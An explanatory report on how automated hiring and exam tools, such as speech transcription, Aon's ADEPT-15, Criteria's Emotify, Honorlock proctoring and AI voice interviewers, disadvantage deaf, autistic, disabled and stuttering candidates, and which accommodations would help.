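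Wu and Jain tested longer passages. Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts of about 600 words aloud, and the researchers transcribed their speech with Whisper-base, a small OpenAI speech recognition model. The median error rate was 49.5%, or nearly 300 errors per script. That rate is close to the 2024 figure. Whisper-base is far from the best system available in 2026, and a stronger model would probably do better. Neither experiment shows how well today's leading systems transcribe a deaf candidate's interview answers.

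Wu and Jain also tried adapting the model to each speaker. A hearing partner corrected the captions, the deaf participant recorded short sentences containing the words the model had missed, and the researchers retrained the model on those recordings. After four rounds, the median error rate fell to 34.5%, which is still about one word in three. Participants recorded only about four and a half minutes of speech each, but several found the work tiring. They were more willing to do it for something important, such as a work meeting. An employer that required it before an interview would give deaf candidates an extra task and would have to store recordings of their voices.

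A simple calculation shows how such errors could affect a score. Suppose an answer contains six key phrases of three words each, and the scorer gives one point for each phrase that appears correctly in the transcript. If errors occur at random, the expected score is:

expected score = 6 × (1 − error rate)³

A candidate can expect 5.1 points for an answer when the error rate is 5%, but less than one point for the same answer when it is 50%. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because language models can often guess a garbled phrase from the words around it.

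But guessing can also change what the candidate said. One of Wu and Jain's participants complained that captioning tools sometimes replace a word because it "doesn't fit the context". The resulting sentence may still make sense, so a recruiter who reads only the transcript has no reason to question it.

### Which changes would have helped

Captions would have helped D.K. follow the questions, but even perfect captions would not have changed how software transcribed her answers. The table compares the captions she used with several alternatives, assuming that the employer scores transcripts.

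| Arrangement | Could she follow the questions? | Would the scorer receive what she said? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser captions and spoken answers | Partly | Not reliably |
| Accurate subtitles and spoken answers | Yes | Not reliably |
| CART for the questions and spoken answers | Yes, with few errors | Not reliably |
| Written questions and a human transcript of her answers | Yes | If the transcriber understands her |
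| Written questions and typed answers | Yes | Yes |

Replacing the speech recognition system with a person may not be enough. *Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users*, an older study of human and automatic transcription, warns that human listeners also often fail to understand deaf speech. In a study by DeVries and colleagues, a trained researcher who repeated each participant's commands to Alexa did not understand everyone. But one participant whom Alexa struggled to understand had worked in government, where hearing colleagues could follow the participant's speech. D.K. seems to have been in a similar position, since customers who spoke to her by telephone gave her good ratings. A recruiter might have understood her well, particularly in a live conversation, where they could ask her to repeat something.

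Typed answers would have avoided the problem, but only if D.K. had been given more time. DeVries and colleagues cite research showing that typing takes three to four times as long as speaking. If D.K. had two minutes to speak on each of 12 questions, typing the same answers would have taken 72 to 96 minutes instead of 24. If Intuit had let her type but kept the original time limit, her answers would have been much shorter than other candidates', and she might have lost marks for lack of detail.

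Typing was already part of D.K.'s work, since she supported her team through text messages and video meetings. Intuit might still object that typing would hide an ability it needed to assess, because the job required managers to communicate effectively with people of different skill levels and personalities, and some of that communication was presumably spoken. But if Intuit wanted to know how well colleagues would understand her speech, it should have asked people to judge, because a speech recognition error rate only measures how well a machine understands her. Her supervisors had worked with her for years and, according to the complaint, had praised her communication.

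## Personality tests, games and emotion tests in hiring

Captions would have changed how D.K. received her interview questions without changing the questions. Changing only how a test is delivered doesn't work when a disability affects the trait or skill that the test measures. The ACLU has filed complaints against two companies, Aon and Criteria, over hiring tests that it says have this problem.

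### Aon's ADEPT-15 personality test

Aon is a consulting company that says it runs more than 30 million assessments a year. In May 2024 the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the US, to investigate Aon. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* accuses Aon of advertising its tests as "bias-free" when they probably disadvantage disabled applicants. The ACLU had already filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer on behalf of an autistic applicant who had taken two of the tests.

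ADEPT-15 scores 15 traits, such as Drive, Liveliness and Positivity. The candidate sees two statements at a time, usually a pair that Aon considers equally flattering. They have to choose the one they agree with more and mark how strongly they agree. They cannot skip a pair or reject both. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the candidate's traits and uses it to pick the next pair from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. The employer can receive a score for each trait, an overall score for fit with the job, and suggested interview questions.

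Aon has published few of the statements. The ACLU took some from a demonstration video and others from its client's memory, and compared them with items from two questionnaires that clinicians use when assessing people for autism, the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ) and the Ritvo scale (RAADS-R). These are some of the closest matches, in paraphrase:

| ADEPT-15 statement | Item in an autism questionnaire |
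|---|---|
| I have trouble telling how someone feels from their face | I can easily tell what someone feels from their face (AQ) |
| I do better when things are predictable | I prefer to do things the same way every time (AQ) |
| I have offended people without realizing it | People often tell me I was impolite when I thought I was polite (AQ) |
| I tend to avoid large groups | I find it intimidating to talk to several people at once (RAADS-R) |

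The first match is striking because the two statements are near opposites, and an autistic person might well answer both in ways that distinguish them from other people. Other matches are looser, since almost any personality test includes a statement about enjoying company. The ACLU also naturally chose the statements that looked most clinical, and similar wording doesn't show that autistic people score lower.

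The ACLU has better evidence on that point. Ten of the 15 traits come from the five-factor model, the most common description of personality in psychology. A 2019 meta-analysis cited in the complaint found that autistic people tend to score lower on four of the five factors, including extraversion and openness, and higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel unpleasant emotions. Another found high neuroticism and low conscientiousness among people with depression and anxiety. Aon's Positivity and Composure traits derive from neuroticism, so people with these conditions would probably score lower on both. However, the ACLU cites no ADEPT-15 scores from autistic or depressed people, and the effect on hiring would depend on which traits an employer used and where it set the pass mark.

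The ACLU's argument about adaptive testing is weaker than its others. The ACLU suggests that because the software adapts to earlier answers, autistic candidates will see more extreme statements and end up with more extreme scores. But an adaptive test chooses statements near a person's estimated level to measure that level more precisely, which should not make the score more extreme.

### Aon's reply and its evidence

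Aon told Legal Dive that its assessments follow industry best practices and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. A low trait score does less damage if a recruiter also reads the application. But Aon promotes its tests as a way to remove applicants before anyone reads a résumé, and one client it features in its marketing screened out 62% of its applicants.

According to the ACLU, the only step that Aon's 166-page technical manual describes for preventing disability bias was a review by outside attorneys, who removed or reworded statements that mentioned seeing, speaking or hearing. That would help blind and deaf candidates, but nothing in the manual indicates that a psychologist or an autistic person looked for statements that resemble diagnostic questions.

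Aon also tested whether ADEPT-15 gives consistent results by having the same people take it twice, two weeks apart. It measured reliability as the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Aon advises employers not to buy tests with a reliability below 0.7, but ten of ADEPT-15's 15 traits fell below that. The lowest was Awareness, Aon's version of emotional intelligence, at 0.44.

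Suppose a group of candidates scores at the 16th percentile for Awareness, and the employer rejects the bottom 20%. If scores follow a normal distribution and these candidates retook the test two weeks later, they would average about the 33rd percentile, and roughly two thirds of them would pass. Awareness is the trait that overlaps most with autism questionnaires, so an autistic candidate could be rejected over a score that would have been different on another day.

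In a case study, Aon reported that candidates who said they were disabled passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This is relevant evidence, but "disabled" covers wheelchair users and people with diabetes as well as autistic people, so the result doesn't show how autistic candidates did. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, developers generally have no data on which test-takers are neurodivergent (having a brain that works differently from most, as autistic people do), so they cannot compare those test-takers' scores with everyone else's.

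### Aon's video interview and memory game

Aon's video interview tool, vidAssess-AI, assesses the same personality traits. The candidate records answers to set questions, speech recognition transcribes them, and a language model labels phrases as positive or negative signs of a trait. For instance, if a candidate said "I like to finish one task before I start another", the model might count it against them on Flexibility. Aon does not score facial expressions because it considers that technology too immature. Typed answers would solve the transcription problem that D.K.'s lawyers worried about, but the software would still score the text for the same traits.

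The third product, gridChallenge, is a nine-round game that measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. The screen briefly highlights circles or arrows, and the candidate memorizes their positions and order. Before recalling them, the candidate does a distracting task, such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical.

Aon's figures show that Black test-takers scored an average of 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers on gridChallenge, its test of working memory. If the pass mark were the white average, about 50% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates would pass. A similar gap for autistic candidates would have a similar effect. The ACLU cites research in which autistic people did worse on other working memory tests, but it has no gridChallenge scores for them.

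The ACLU also found no sign that Aon had checked whether gridChallenge scores predict job performance. Aon's manual describes such a study only for an earlier game called GAME, and Aon found meaningful differences between the two games. An employer that had to defend gridChallenge as job-related would therefore have little evidence.

### Criteria's Emotify

The testing company Criteria says its Emotify test measures emotional intelligence. The test uses tasks with right and wrong answers instead of asking candidates to describe themselves. Criteria's *Emotify* (2020), an information brief for employers, describes the test's three parts. In each of the 30 rounds of Matching Faces, the candidate sees a face and a word for an emotion and has three seconds to decide whether they match. In Emotional Ties, the candidate reads about everyday situations and predicts how people will feel. In each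 of the 14 rounds of Emotions in Action, the candidate chooses the best way to manage an emotion. The reading tasks allow up to a minute per round. The software combines the results into a percentile and places the candidate in one of five bands, from "Far Below Average" to "Far Above Average".

On October 6, 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria. The ACLU (2026) argues in its press release that Emotify closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic applicants. The ACLU's earlier complaint about Aon described one such test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people interpret photographs of the area around the eyes. The Matching Faces part of Emotify is clearly similar, but the resemblance is less obvious in the other two parts, which use written situations. Criteria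 does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint.

The ACLU also argues that Emotify probably counts as a disability inquiry or medical examination, which would make it unlawful before a job offer. In California, whether it counts depends on whether the game is likely to reveal a disability. A low score could also come from poor eyesight or a small phone screen, so the game identifies autism far less reliably than a diagnosis would. But clinicians' screening questionnaires are also far less reliable than a diagnosis, and they only suggest who needs a fuller assessment.

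Criteria's evidence of reliability is stronger than Aon's. When 322 people took Emotify twice, about two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.77. Emotify scores also correlate at 0.57 with an established test of emotional understanding, which suggests that the two tests measure something similar.

The evidence that Emotify predicts behavior at work is much thinner. Among 931 people, the correlation between scores and reports of experiencing a lot of conflict at work was −0.19. Squared, that means scores account for less than 4% of the variation in reported conflict. The reports were also people's descriptions of themselves, not managers' ratings or measures of their work. Criteria points to case studies with employers for further evidence.

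Another of Criteria's results could support the ACLU. Among 770 people, those who scored lower on Emotions in Action reported slightly more stress on a well-known questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. Criteria presents this correlation of −0.13 as a sign that the test is valid, but it also means that the score carries some information about mental health, though very little.

Reading emotions is surely useful in some jobs. *It Works Without Words*, research on a different face-matching test from Criteria's *Emotify*, argues that the skill can matter for job performance, leadership and bargaining. An employer hiring sales staff or managers could reasonably want to assess it. But Criteria's help page describes *Emotify* as "appropriate for any role". A payroll clerk who rarely meets customers could lose a job for misreading photographs, with three seconds for each.

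Criteria's brief also counts it as a strength that interactive tests do not reveal what they measure, which makes answers harder to fake. This conflicts with the EEOC's advice to tell applicants in advance what a test measures. An autistic applicant who expects a general skills game does not find out that it involves reading faces until the first face appears, and then has three seconds to respond.

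### Seventeen disabled people try the tests

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, has studied how disabled people experience tests like these. For *Screened Out* (2024), Luria, Scherer and colleagues recruited 17 people with a range of disabilities, most often cognitive, vision or mobility. Eleven did or wanted hourly work, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the participants each attempted seven or eight tests over two sessions of up to two hours, then gave an hour-long interview.

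The researchers used practice versions of the tests from test preparation companies and could not confirm that they were identical to employers' versions. The tests included a personality questionnaire, several games, an emotion test and a recorded video interview. In the emotion test, participants had three minutes to identify the emotions in 40 photographs.

Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. Participants did worst on an arithmetic game in which equations appeared around the screen and vanished after a few seconds. They had to click the ones that matched a target number. Seven people could not complete the game, and nine of the ten who finished scored below the fifth percentile. In a group of ten, one person at most would typically score that low.

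The study had no comparison group of non-disabled people, and the percentiles probably compare participants with job seekers who were practicing for real tests. Luria and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to disabled people in general. Still, it is hard to attribute such a lopsided result to chance or to the job seekers' practice, and the participants' descriptions explain much of it. Most of the blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One got through a balloon-inflating game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, a technique that many screen reader users would not know.

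Several participants had already shown they could do demanding work. A lawyer with a brain injury who takes depositions and argues motions in court scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games. Lawyers rarely chase moving objects on a screen, so a law firm would learn little from that score.

Participants also did poorly on the emotion test. Two could not complete it, and the other 15 averaged 31.2 out of 100. An autistic participant explained that many autistic people use social context to work out how someone feels, and a photograph provides none. If so, the test could underestimate how well they read a colleague in conversation.

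The video interview used AI to classify facial expressions. Fourteen people completed it, recording nine answers each, and the software labeled only two of those 126 answers "happy". Both came from the same person, whose other seven answers it labeled "disgust". One participant could not really smile or frown because a shotgun blast had severely disfigured their face. Without results from non-disabled people, nobody can say how much of this is disability bias and how much is bad software, but employers should not rely on the software either way.

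Most participants thought the tests would reveal their disability to an employer, through either their results or a request for accommodation. Some thought better design could fix the problem and wanted more options, such as audio instructions and adjustable text, while others thought certain tests were inherently discriminatory. Both views can be right because they apply to different tests.

### When extra time helps

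One game in the CDT study has 85 rounds, each showing seven objects in a row, and the player has to say quickly which way the middle one is facing. Suppose an employer uses a game like this to assess attention to detail for a job checking insurance claims. A candidate with a hand tremor sees the right answer at once but cannot press the key before the round ends. Claims checkers don't have to react within a second, so a longer time limit would let her show her accuracy without hiding anything the employer needs to know.

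A longer time limit helps her only if the game scores accuracy. If it scores reaction time, the employer should drop the game for this job.

The amount of extra time also matters. One of the practice platforms in the CDT study offered only one extra-time setting, 25%, and the other offered no specific accommodations. Ben, the screen reader user in the earlier example, needed a third more time than Ana to finish the 20-minute test. With 25% more time, he would reach only 37 or 38 of the 40 questions and score about 34, two marks below her.

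A candidate may need an accommodation for a hiring test but not for the job itself. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions for Human Resources Advisors and Managers*, on hiring for its public service, rejects an objection employers sometimes raise, that a person who needs extra time on a test will also need it at work. Tests usually combine time pressure with high stakes, which can make them harder than the job for someone with anxiety or a disability that slows processing.

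Researchers disagree about what extra time has to achieve to be fair. The strict standard is that it should raise disabled people's scores and leave everyone else's unchanged. A looser standard, often called differential boost, requires only that disabled people gain more. Suppose that double time raises disabled candidates' average score from 40 to 47 and other candidates' from 50 to 52, with a standard deviation of 10. These gains of 0.7 and 0.2 standard deviations meet the looser standard but not the strict one. If both groups gained five points, extra time would meet neither standard, and a non-disabled candidate could fairly complain that it gave disabled candidates a five-point advantage.

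The complaint has some basis, since on some cognitive tests extra time raises scores for people with and without learning disabilities. But a general gain means that the original limit was holding back people who knew the answers. If the job doesn't require speed, the employer can relax the limit for everyone until nearly all candidates finish. Giving one person extra time then doesn't disadvantage the others, as in Ben's case.

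Timed games are especially likely to have this problem because they often use short time limits to make the task harder. Designers could separate time limits that serve different purposes. In gridChallenge, how long the pattern stays on the screen affects how hard it is to remember, so a longer display may change what the game measures. The time allowed for clicking the answer mostly tests how quickly people can move their hands. A candidate with a tremor could get more time to click and still face the same memory task as everyone else.

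### When the employer needs a different test

Extra time for each pair of statements, large print or a human reader wouldn't change an autistic candidate's Awareness score on ADEPT-15, because none of these changes the honest answer to a statement about having trouble reading faces. Only a false answer would raise the score, and the employer presumably doesn't want candidates to answer falsely.

Criteria's *Making Time Adjustments to Accommodate Accessibility Needs* lists Emotify among the tests whose time limits employers can extend, but notes that another adjustment is sometimes more appropriate. Double time would give candidates six seconds for each face instead of three. That could help someone who reads the word slowly or has trouble pressing a button, and it might help some autistic candidates who recognize expressions accurately but slowly. It would not help a blind candidate or supply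 the social context that the CDT participant missed.

The employer therefore has to know why the candidate has difficulty with the test, but doesn't need a diagnosis. Criteria's *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements* sensibly recommends discussing the format with the candidate to find out whether they can do the task at all. If a candidate says "I can't judge emotions from photographs", the employer has enough information to decide. Criteria tells candidates who want an accommodation to contact the employer, so a recruiter who doesn't know what Emotify involves may offer extra time to someone who cannot benefit from it.

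An employer that does need to assess the skill, for example to hire helpline staff, could replace the photographs with a practice call in which an actor plays a distressed customer. Candidates could then use the person's words, tone and situation, as they would at work. Someone who still missed the distress might be unsuited to the job, and the call would give the employer a much better reason to conclude that than a score from Matching Faces.

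For the payroll clerk, the employer should leave the test out. Aon's ADEPT-15 makes this easy because employers can choose to measure only some of its 15 traits. Dropping Awareness for every applicant would also protect autistic people who never ask for an accommodation, perhaps because they don't know what the test measures or don't want to disclose that they're autistic.

An employer that keeps the test for everyone else can waive it for the candidate and rely on the interview and work history. Some employers refuse to do this. *Standards applied in the accommodation process*, from OPM, the agency that manages hiring for the US government, rules out exemptions from OPM's USA Hire assessments as an accommodation. A waiver leaves the employer with less information and makes that candidate harder to compare with the others. But the ADA still requires an employer that refuses waivers to consider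 a different test, and offering more time on a test the candidate cannot do does not meet that requirement.

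## Remote exam proctoring and approved accommodations

A candidate can be approved for the right accommodation and still not get it. The risk is greatest in remote exams, because a university or licensing body approves the accommodation but another company's software and staff often run the exam.

Universities and licensing bodies monitor remote exams to deter cheating. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of monitoring: a person watches the student live, someone reviews the recording later, or software flags suspicious moments for a person to check. Honorlock, a product that many US universities use, combines automated monitoring with staff who can message a student during the exam.

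### How behavior becomes a flag

Proctoring software receives webcam video, microphone audio and a record of activity on the computer. When it detects behavior that might indicate cheating, it marks that behavior with a proctoring flag. It can detect that a test taker's face has left the picture, but it can't determine why.

| What the software detects | Why it looks suspicious | A disability-related reason |
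|---|---|---|
| No face in view | The student may be checking notes | An approved restroom or medication break |
| Eyes or head turned away | The student may be reading from another source | Uncontrolled eye movement, or use of a desktop magnifier |
| Speech | Someone may be helping | Reading questions aloud, or text-to-speech software |
| Certain key combinations | The student may be copying text or opening another program | Shortcuts for a screen reader |
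| Unusual movement | The student may be handling notes or a phone | Stimming (repeated movements or sounds, common among autistic people) |

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) describes what an instructor receives from another product, Respondus Monitor. The software turns each student's flags into a priority score of low, medium or high, and lists the high-priority recordings first. The instructor can then watch the flagged parts instead of the whole exam. In the four courses studied, 13% of students had a high score. At that rate, an instructor with 200 students would start with 26 recordings already labeled as needing review.

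The instructor decides whether a student cheated, but in a live-proctored exam the proctor can interrupt the student or end the exam before the instructor knows anything about it.

### Where an approved accommodation gets lost

Students usually keep their extra time in a remote exam because it is set in Canvas, the online platform where many students open their exams. The University of Missouri System's *Setting accommodations for Canvas tests with Honorlock* (2024) explains that Honorlock automatically applies the extra time set in Canvas.

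Breaks are harder to accommodate. If a student with Crohn's disease leaves her chair for an approved restroom break during a two-hour exam, the software may report "Face not clearly visible", according to UW-Madison's instructor guide, *Honorlock*. Ohio State's *Honorlock and Accessibility* adds that instructors cannot exempt one student from an exam's settings, so they have to proctor that student another way if a setting contradicts an accommodation. UW-Madison's *Honorlock Accessibility and Usability Information (Student)*, which the university no longer updates, described the same limit as applying "even if those settings contradict a student's accommodations."

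In a toolkit for universities, Honorlock (2026) says its product is fully ADA-compliant and lets instructors provide accommodations for specific students. Instructors do this by typing a note. One of Seton Hall University's sample notes reads, "Jane Smith is allowed a 5-minute restroom break." Honorlock's proctors use the note to see what to permit, but none of the universities' guides suggests that it changes what the software flags. Students cannot see the note, so they cannot check that their instructor entered it.

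An instructor's standard rules can also conflict with an accommodation. UW-Madison warns that telling students to clear their desks conflicts with approval to have food or a medical device, and that banning headphones conflicts with the use of a screen reader. The software can create obstacles too. At Ohio State, Honorlock blurs the screen and adds a flag if a student presses certain key combinations, which may include shortcuts for assistive technology.

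A human proctor can also refuse an approved accommodation. Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and post-traumatic stress disorder, took the LSAT, the US law school admission test, through the proctoring company ProctorU. Bergan had approval for extra time and for breaks to eat, take medication and use the restroom. In Bergan's account, published in *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), the remote proctor refused the breaks and insisted that Bergan stay in view of the camera. By the last section, Bergan badly needed the restroom and was "just clicking through answers trying to complete the test."

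It is unclear from the account why the proctor refused the break. The approval may never have reached the proctor, a problem that better record-sharing would fix. Or the proctor may have seen it and applied the standard rule anyway, which would call for better training. In either case, a telephone line to the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, could have let Bergan take the break during the exam instead of complaining afterwards.

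### What sixteen students reported

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 students at US colleges and universities. All had official testing accommodations and had taken a proctored online exam in the previous two years. The researchers recruited five at their own university and the other 11 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They interviewed each student for about an hour on Zoom, then sorted the students' comments into themes.

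Many students described changing their behavior to avoid being flagged. They sat still, stared at the screen and stayed within range of the camera. One who bites her nails put up a sign reminding herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Seven said monitoring hurt their concentration. Students put some of their effort into looking honest, which an exam should not measure.

A live proctor flagged one student for using a screen magnifier and for leaning toward the screen to read, and her exam ended when she reached the maximum number of flags. She explained why she was moving, but the proctor replied that they were following procedure. When she retook the exam, a more lenient proctor flagged her less often. Her needs had not changed, so the result seems to have depended largely on the proctor.

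Another student could not find a way to contact the proctor and finished the exam in a wet diaper. Others lost part of their extra time, did not receive their accommodations at all, or had to request them again for every exam.

The students also saw benefits. Most accepted that universities have to prevent cheating, and one was able to take a quiz from the hospital. Another got permission to turn off video monitoring after telling the disability office that it stopped her from concentrating.

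The study identifies problems but cannot show how common they are. Fifteen of the 16 students reported a mental health or psychological disability and only three reported vision loss, so it provides more evidence about anxiety than about screen readers. The researchers relied on students' memories and had no recordings or flag counts. The student with the magnifier believed she got more flags than her classmates, but she based this only on talking to them.

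### How often flags are wrong

No published study seems to have measured how often proctoring software flags disabled students compared with other students. The closest evidence concerns skin tone. Yoder-Himes and colleagues reviewed exam reports for about 357 students at the University of Louisville in late 2020. Students with the darkest skin averaged 6.07 flags, compared with 1.19 for those with the lightest. The researchers also watched 298 recordings for signs of cheating, which can help separate false flags from correct ones. A university could repeat the study with volunteers who have registered with its disability office.

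Accessibility reports do not fill this gap. In its August report, Honorlock (2026) says that its student software supports 47 of 50 criteria in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. These criteria cover things like whether students can reach every button from the keyboard, not whether the software flags them for looking away. In the July version, Honorlock (2026) reported that screen readers did not announce warnings such as "We cannot see you clearly", so a blind student might have carried on without knowing about the problem. Honorlock had fixed this by August, but it checked the repair itself and did not test it with JAWS, a common screen reader for Windows.

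Without measured rates, an invented example can at least show how false flags add up. Suppose 10,000 students take an exam, and 1,000 of them have needs that make them look away from the screen. In both groups, 1% of students cheat and the software flags 80% of the cheaters. It also flags 15% of the honest students who need to look away and 5% of the other honest students. The share of flags that are correct is:

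correct share = (cheating rate × detection rate) / (cheating rate × detection rate + honest rate × false-flag rate)

| | Students who need to look away | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cheaters | 10 | 90 |
| Cheaters flagged | 8 | 72 |
| Honest students flagged | about 148 | about 446 |
| Total flagged | about 156 | about 518 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 5% | 14% |

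Because cheating is rare, most flags are wrong whether or not a student needs to look away. But a flag is correct only about one time in 20 for students who need to look away, compared with one in seven for everyone else. These students are 10% of the total and receive 23% of the flags, although they cheat no more than anyone else. Even if 10% of students cheated, flags would be correct 37% of the time for students who need to look away and 64% of the time for everyone else.

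Repeated exams make the problem worse. If each exam carried an independent 15% risk of a false flag, an honest student would have a 56% chance of at least one over five exams. In practice, the software would probably flag the same students repeatedly, because their needs don't change between exams. An instructor who treats a second flag as confirmation of the first may be mistaking the effects of the same disability for new evidence of cheating.

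### The case for monitoring

Exam bodies argue that cheating devalues the work of honest candidates and makes qualifications less trustworthy. LSAC has some figures to support its concern about remote exams. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* reports that remote candidates were only about 40% of LSAT takers but accounted for most score holds, which delay a result for security reasons. This means a remote candidate was more than 1.5 times as likely as a test-center candidate to have a score held. Like a flag, a hold shows suspicion and does not prove cheating. But LSAC's decision to move to in-person testing also followed a 2025 scandal over services that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*.

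There is less evidence that proctoring software prevents cheating. Kwapisz and colleagues describe the research as inconclusive on whether the software has more than a placebo effect, in which students behave because they believe someone is watching. If that is the main effect, universities could turn off the detectors that cause the most false flags and lose little deterrence.

### Which remedies would work

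Ohio State tells instructors to review the entire exam video and to assure students that flags caused by approved accommodations will not count against them. The advice is good but hard to follow, because an instructor with 200 students taking a two-hour exam would have 400 hours of video to review, and the software's main appeal is that it spares people from watching it all. The Inclusive Design Research Centre warns that reviewers often work under tight time limits and heavy workloads.

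Even careful reviewers would make many mistakes. Suppose they clear 90% of the false flags in the example and confirm 90% of the correct ones. Among the students who need to look away, they would accuse about 15 honest students and seven cheaters. Among the other students, they would accuse about 45 honest students and 65 cheaters. Reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they knew which behavior the university had approved, so the approval should appear beside the recording. Reviewing the recording still could not make up for a break that a proctor had refused.

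The Inclusive Design Research Centre also recommends an appeals process that does not require students to disclose a disability. A student should be able to explain that she was reading with a magnifier without naming her eye condition.

Settings for individual students would prevent some flags. Penn State's *Extended Time and Proctored Exam Accommodations* describes a workaround in which staff create a separate exam for the student. They could then turn off the room scan, in which a student films their surroundings, for someone who cannot lift a laptop. Ohio State suggests that instructors turn on only the settings they need to protect the exam. Students shouldn't have to request an exemption from a room scan that the exam doesn't need.

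A university could also turn off certain flags for certain students. Suppose that ignoring gaze for the 1,000 students in the example cuts false flags from 15% to 5% but also reduces detection from 80% to 60%. The software would miss two more cheaters but wrongly flag 99 fewer honest students. That seems worthwhile for a course exam, though a body that licenses surgeons might reasonably want another safeguard. For an approved five-minute break, the software could keep recording and flag the absence only if it lasted longer. The universities' guides don't describe any such setting.

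When none of these changes is enough, the university can turn the software off. Ohio State's *Honorlock Exam Flexibility for Specific Students* describes a code that staff can enter to disable Honorlock for one attempt. Staff must not give the code to the student because anyone in the course could use it. They should also arrange another form of proctoring. Idaho State University uses a similar code when assistive technology doesn't work with Honorlock's secure browser. Using a code removes the conflict with the software, but the student cannot start until a staff member is available to enter it. The replacement proctor also has to know about any approved breaks, or the student could have the same experience as Bergan.

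### The return to test centers in 2026

In October 2020, disabled law graduates faced remote bar exams that limited bathroom breaks and scratch paper. Wichert (2020) reported for Law360 that they had to choose between going without some accommodations and risking COVID-19 at an in-person exam. Two large exam bodies have now moved most candidates back to test centers, so people who need to test at home must show that they qualify for an exception.

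The LSAT moved to test centers in August 2026. Krinsky writes in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that candidates may test remotely if a test center cannot provide their approved accommodations. People who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a center with space can also apply to test remotely. All remote candidates have a live human proctor.

Some disabled candidates may find a test center easier. Krinsky notes that most of the problems that stopped people from completing the LSAT affected remote candidates, and staff in the room can help when equipment fails. But going to a center doesn't always avoid the proctoring software. The student with the magnifier in the 2025 study already took her proctored exams at a testing center.

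For other people, the obstacle is the journey to the test center. Kilian (2026), in *No Room for Flexibility*, accepts that the security concerns are real but worries about students who already face many hurdles to entering law school. LSAC's exception depends on whether an approved accommodation requires remote testing. A candidate with severe fatigue might be able to use everything at the center but still arrive too exhausted to do well. LSAC would need to treat the journey as part of the exam when it considers her request.

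Under LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions*, candidates must request disability accommodations by the registration deadline, and decisions are final. Someone whose condition worsens after the deadline may have to pay a fee and take a later test. A person with an unpredictable illness would be wise to apply early for remote testing, even if she hopes to use a test center. But LSAC restricts anyone it approves for remote testing to that format, so she may lose the option of testing in person.

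ACCA, a global professional body for accountants, ended most remote exams in March 2026. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, according to *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) by the law firm Kingsley Napley. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* lists only two exceptions, for countries without an exam center and for a diploma in sustainability, and says ACCA will support disabled students at its centers. But Kingsley Napley reports an exception for medical needs. VICTVS, an exam-services company that questions the decision, also says in *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026) that ACCA will consider people with additional support needs case by case. A housebound student who read only ACCA's page would reasonably conclude that she could not take the accountancy exams. If ACCA makes medical exceptions,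 it should list them on that page.

ADA National Network's *Exams and Courses* explains that US law requires exam bodies to offer an accessible place and format or an alternative arrangement. In an interview with the National Federation of the Blind, an LSAC representative described how LSAC delivered paper tests to approved candidates at home during the pandemic. Candidates opened the secure envelope in front of a live remote proctor. Now that far fewer people test remotely, LSAC could also brief each proctor on the candidate's approved breaks before the exam begins.

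## Voice interviewers and people who stutter

People who stutter may repeat a sound or word, stretch a sound, or block, which means they briefly can't get the next sound out. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. A recurring complaint was that voice assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. About 42% of the respondents who stutter used no voice-based AI tools, but an applicant can't avoid them as easily when the only interview offered is an automated phone call.

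Blocks are often silent, so they can make a voice interviewer end an answer too early. Speech recognition can also transcribe repetitions and stretched sounds as the wrong words.

### How a silence ends an answer

*Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice interviewer from the hiring company micro1 that conducts about 1,500 interviews a day. It transcribes each answer as the candidate speaks. A language model then uses that answer, earlier answers and the skills the job requires to write the next question, which the system reads aloud.

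The simplest form of end-of-turn detection is a timer that starts when the candidate falls silent and resets when they speak again. The agent in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment replied in an average of 0.4 to 1.8 seconds, and the timer's limit has to be short for a system to reply that quickly.

Suppose a system waits 0.8 seconds, and a candidate who stutters has a block lasting 2 seconds. The system has asked about an unhappy customer, and the candidate wants to say, "A customer was angry about a late delivery, so I refunded the fee, and she ordered again a week later."

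| Seconds | Candidate | System |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Begins "A customer was angry about a late delivery, so I" | Transcribes the words |
| 4.0 | Blocks on "refunded" | Starts the silence timer |
| 4.8 | Still blocked | Ends the turn and sends the text to the language model |
| 5.5 | Still blocked | Starts asking the next question, about shift work |
| 6.0 | Says "refunded the fee, and she ordered again a week later" | Ignores the words, or records them as the answer about shift work |

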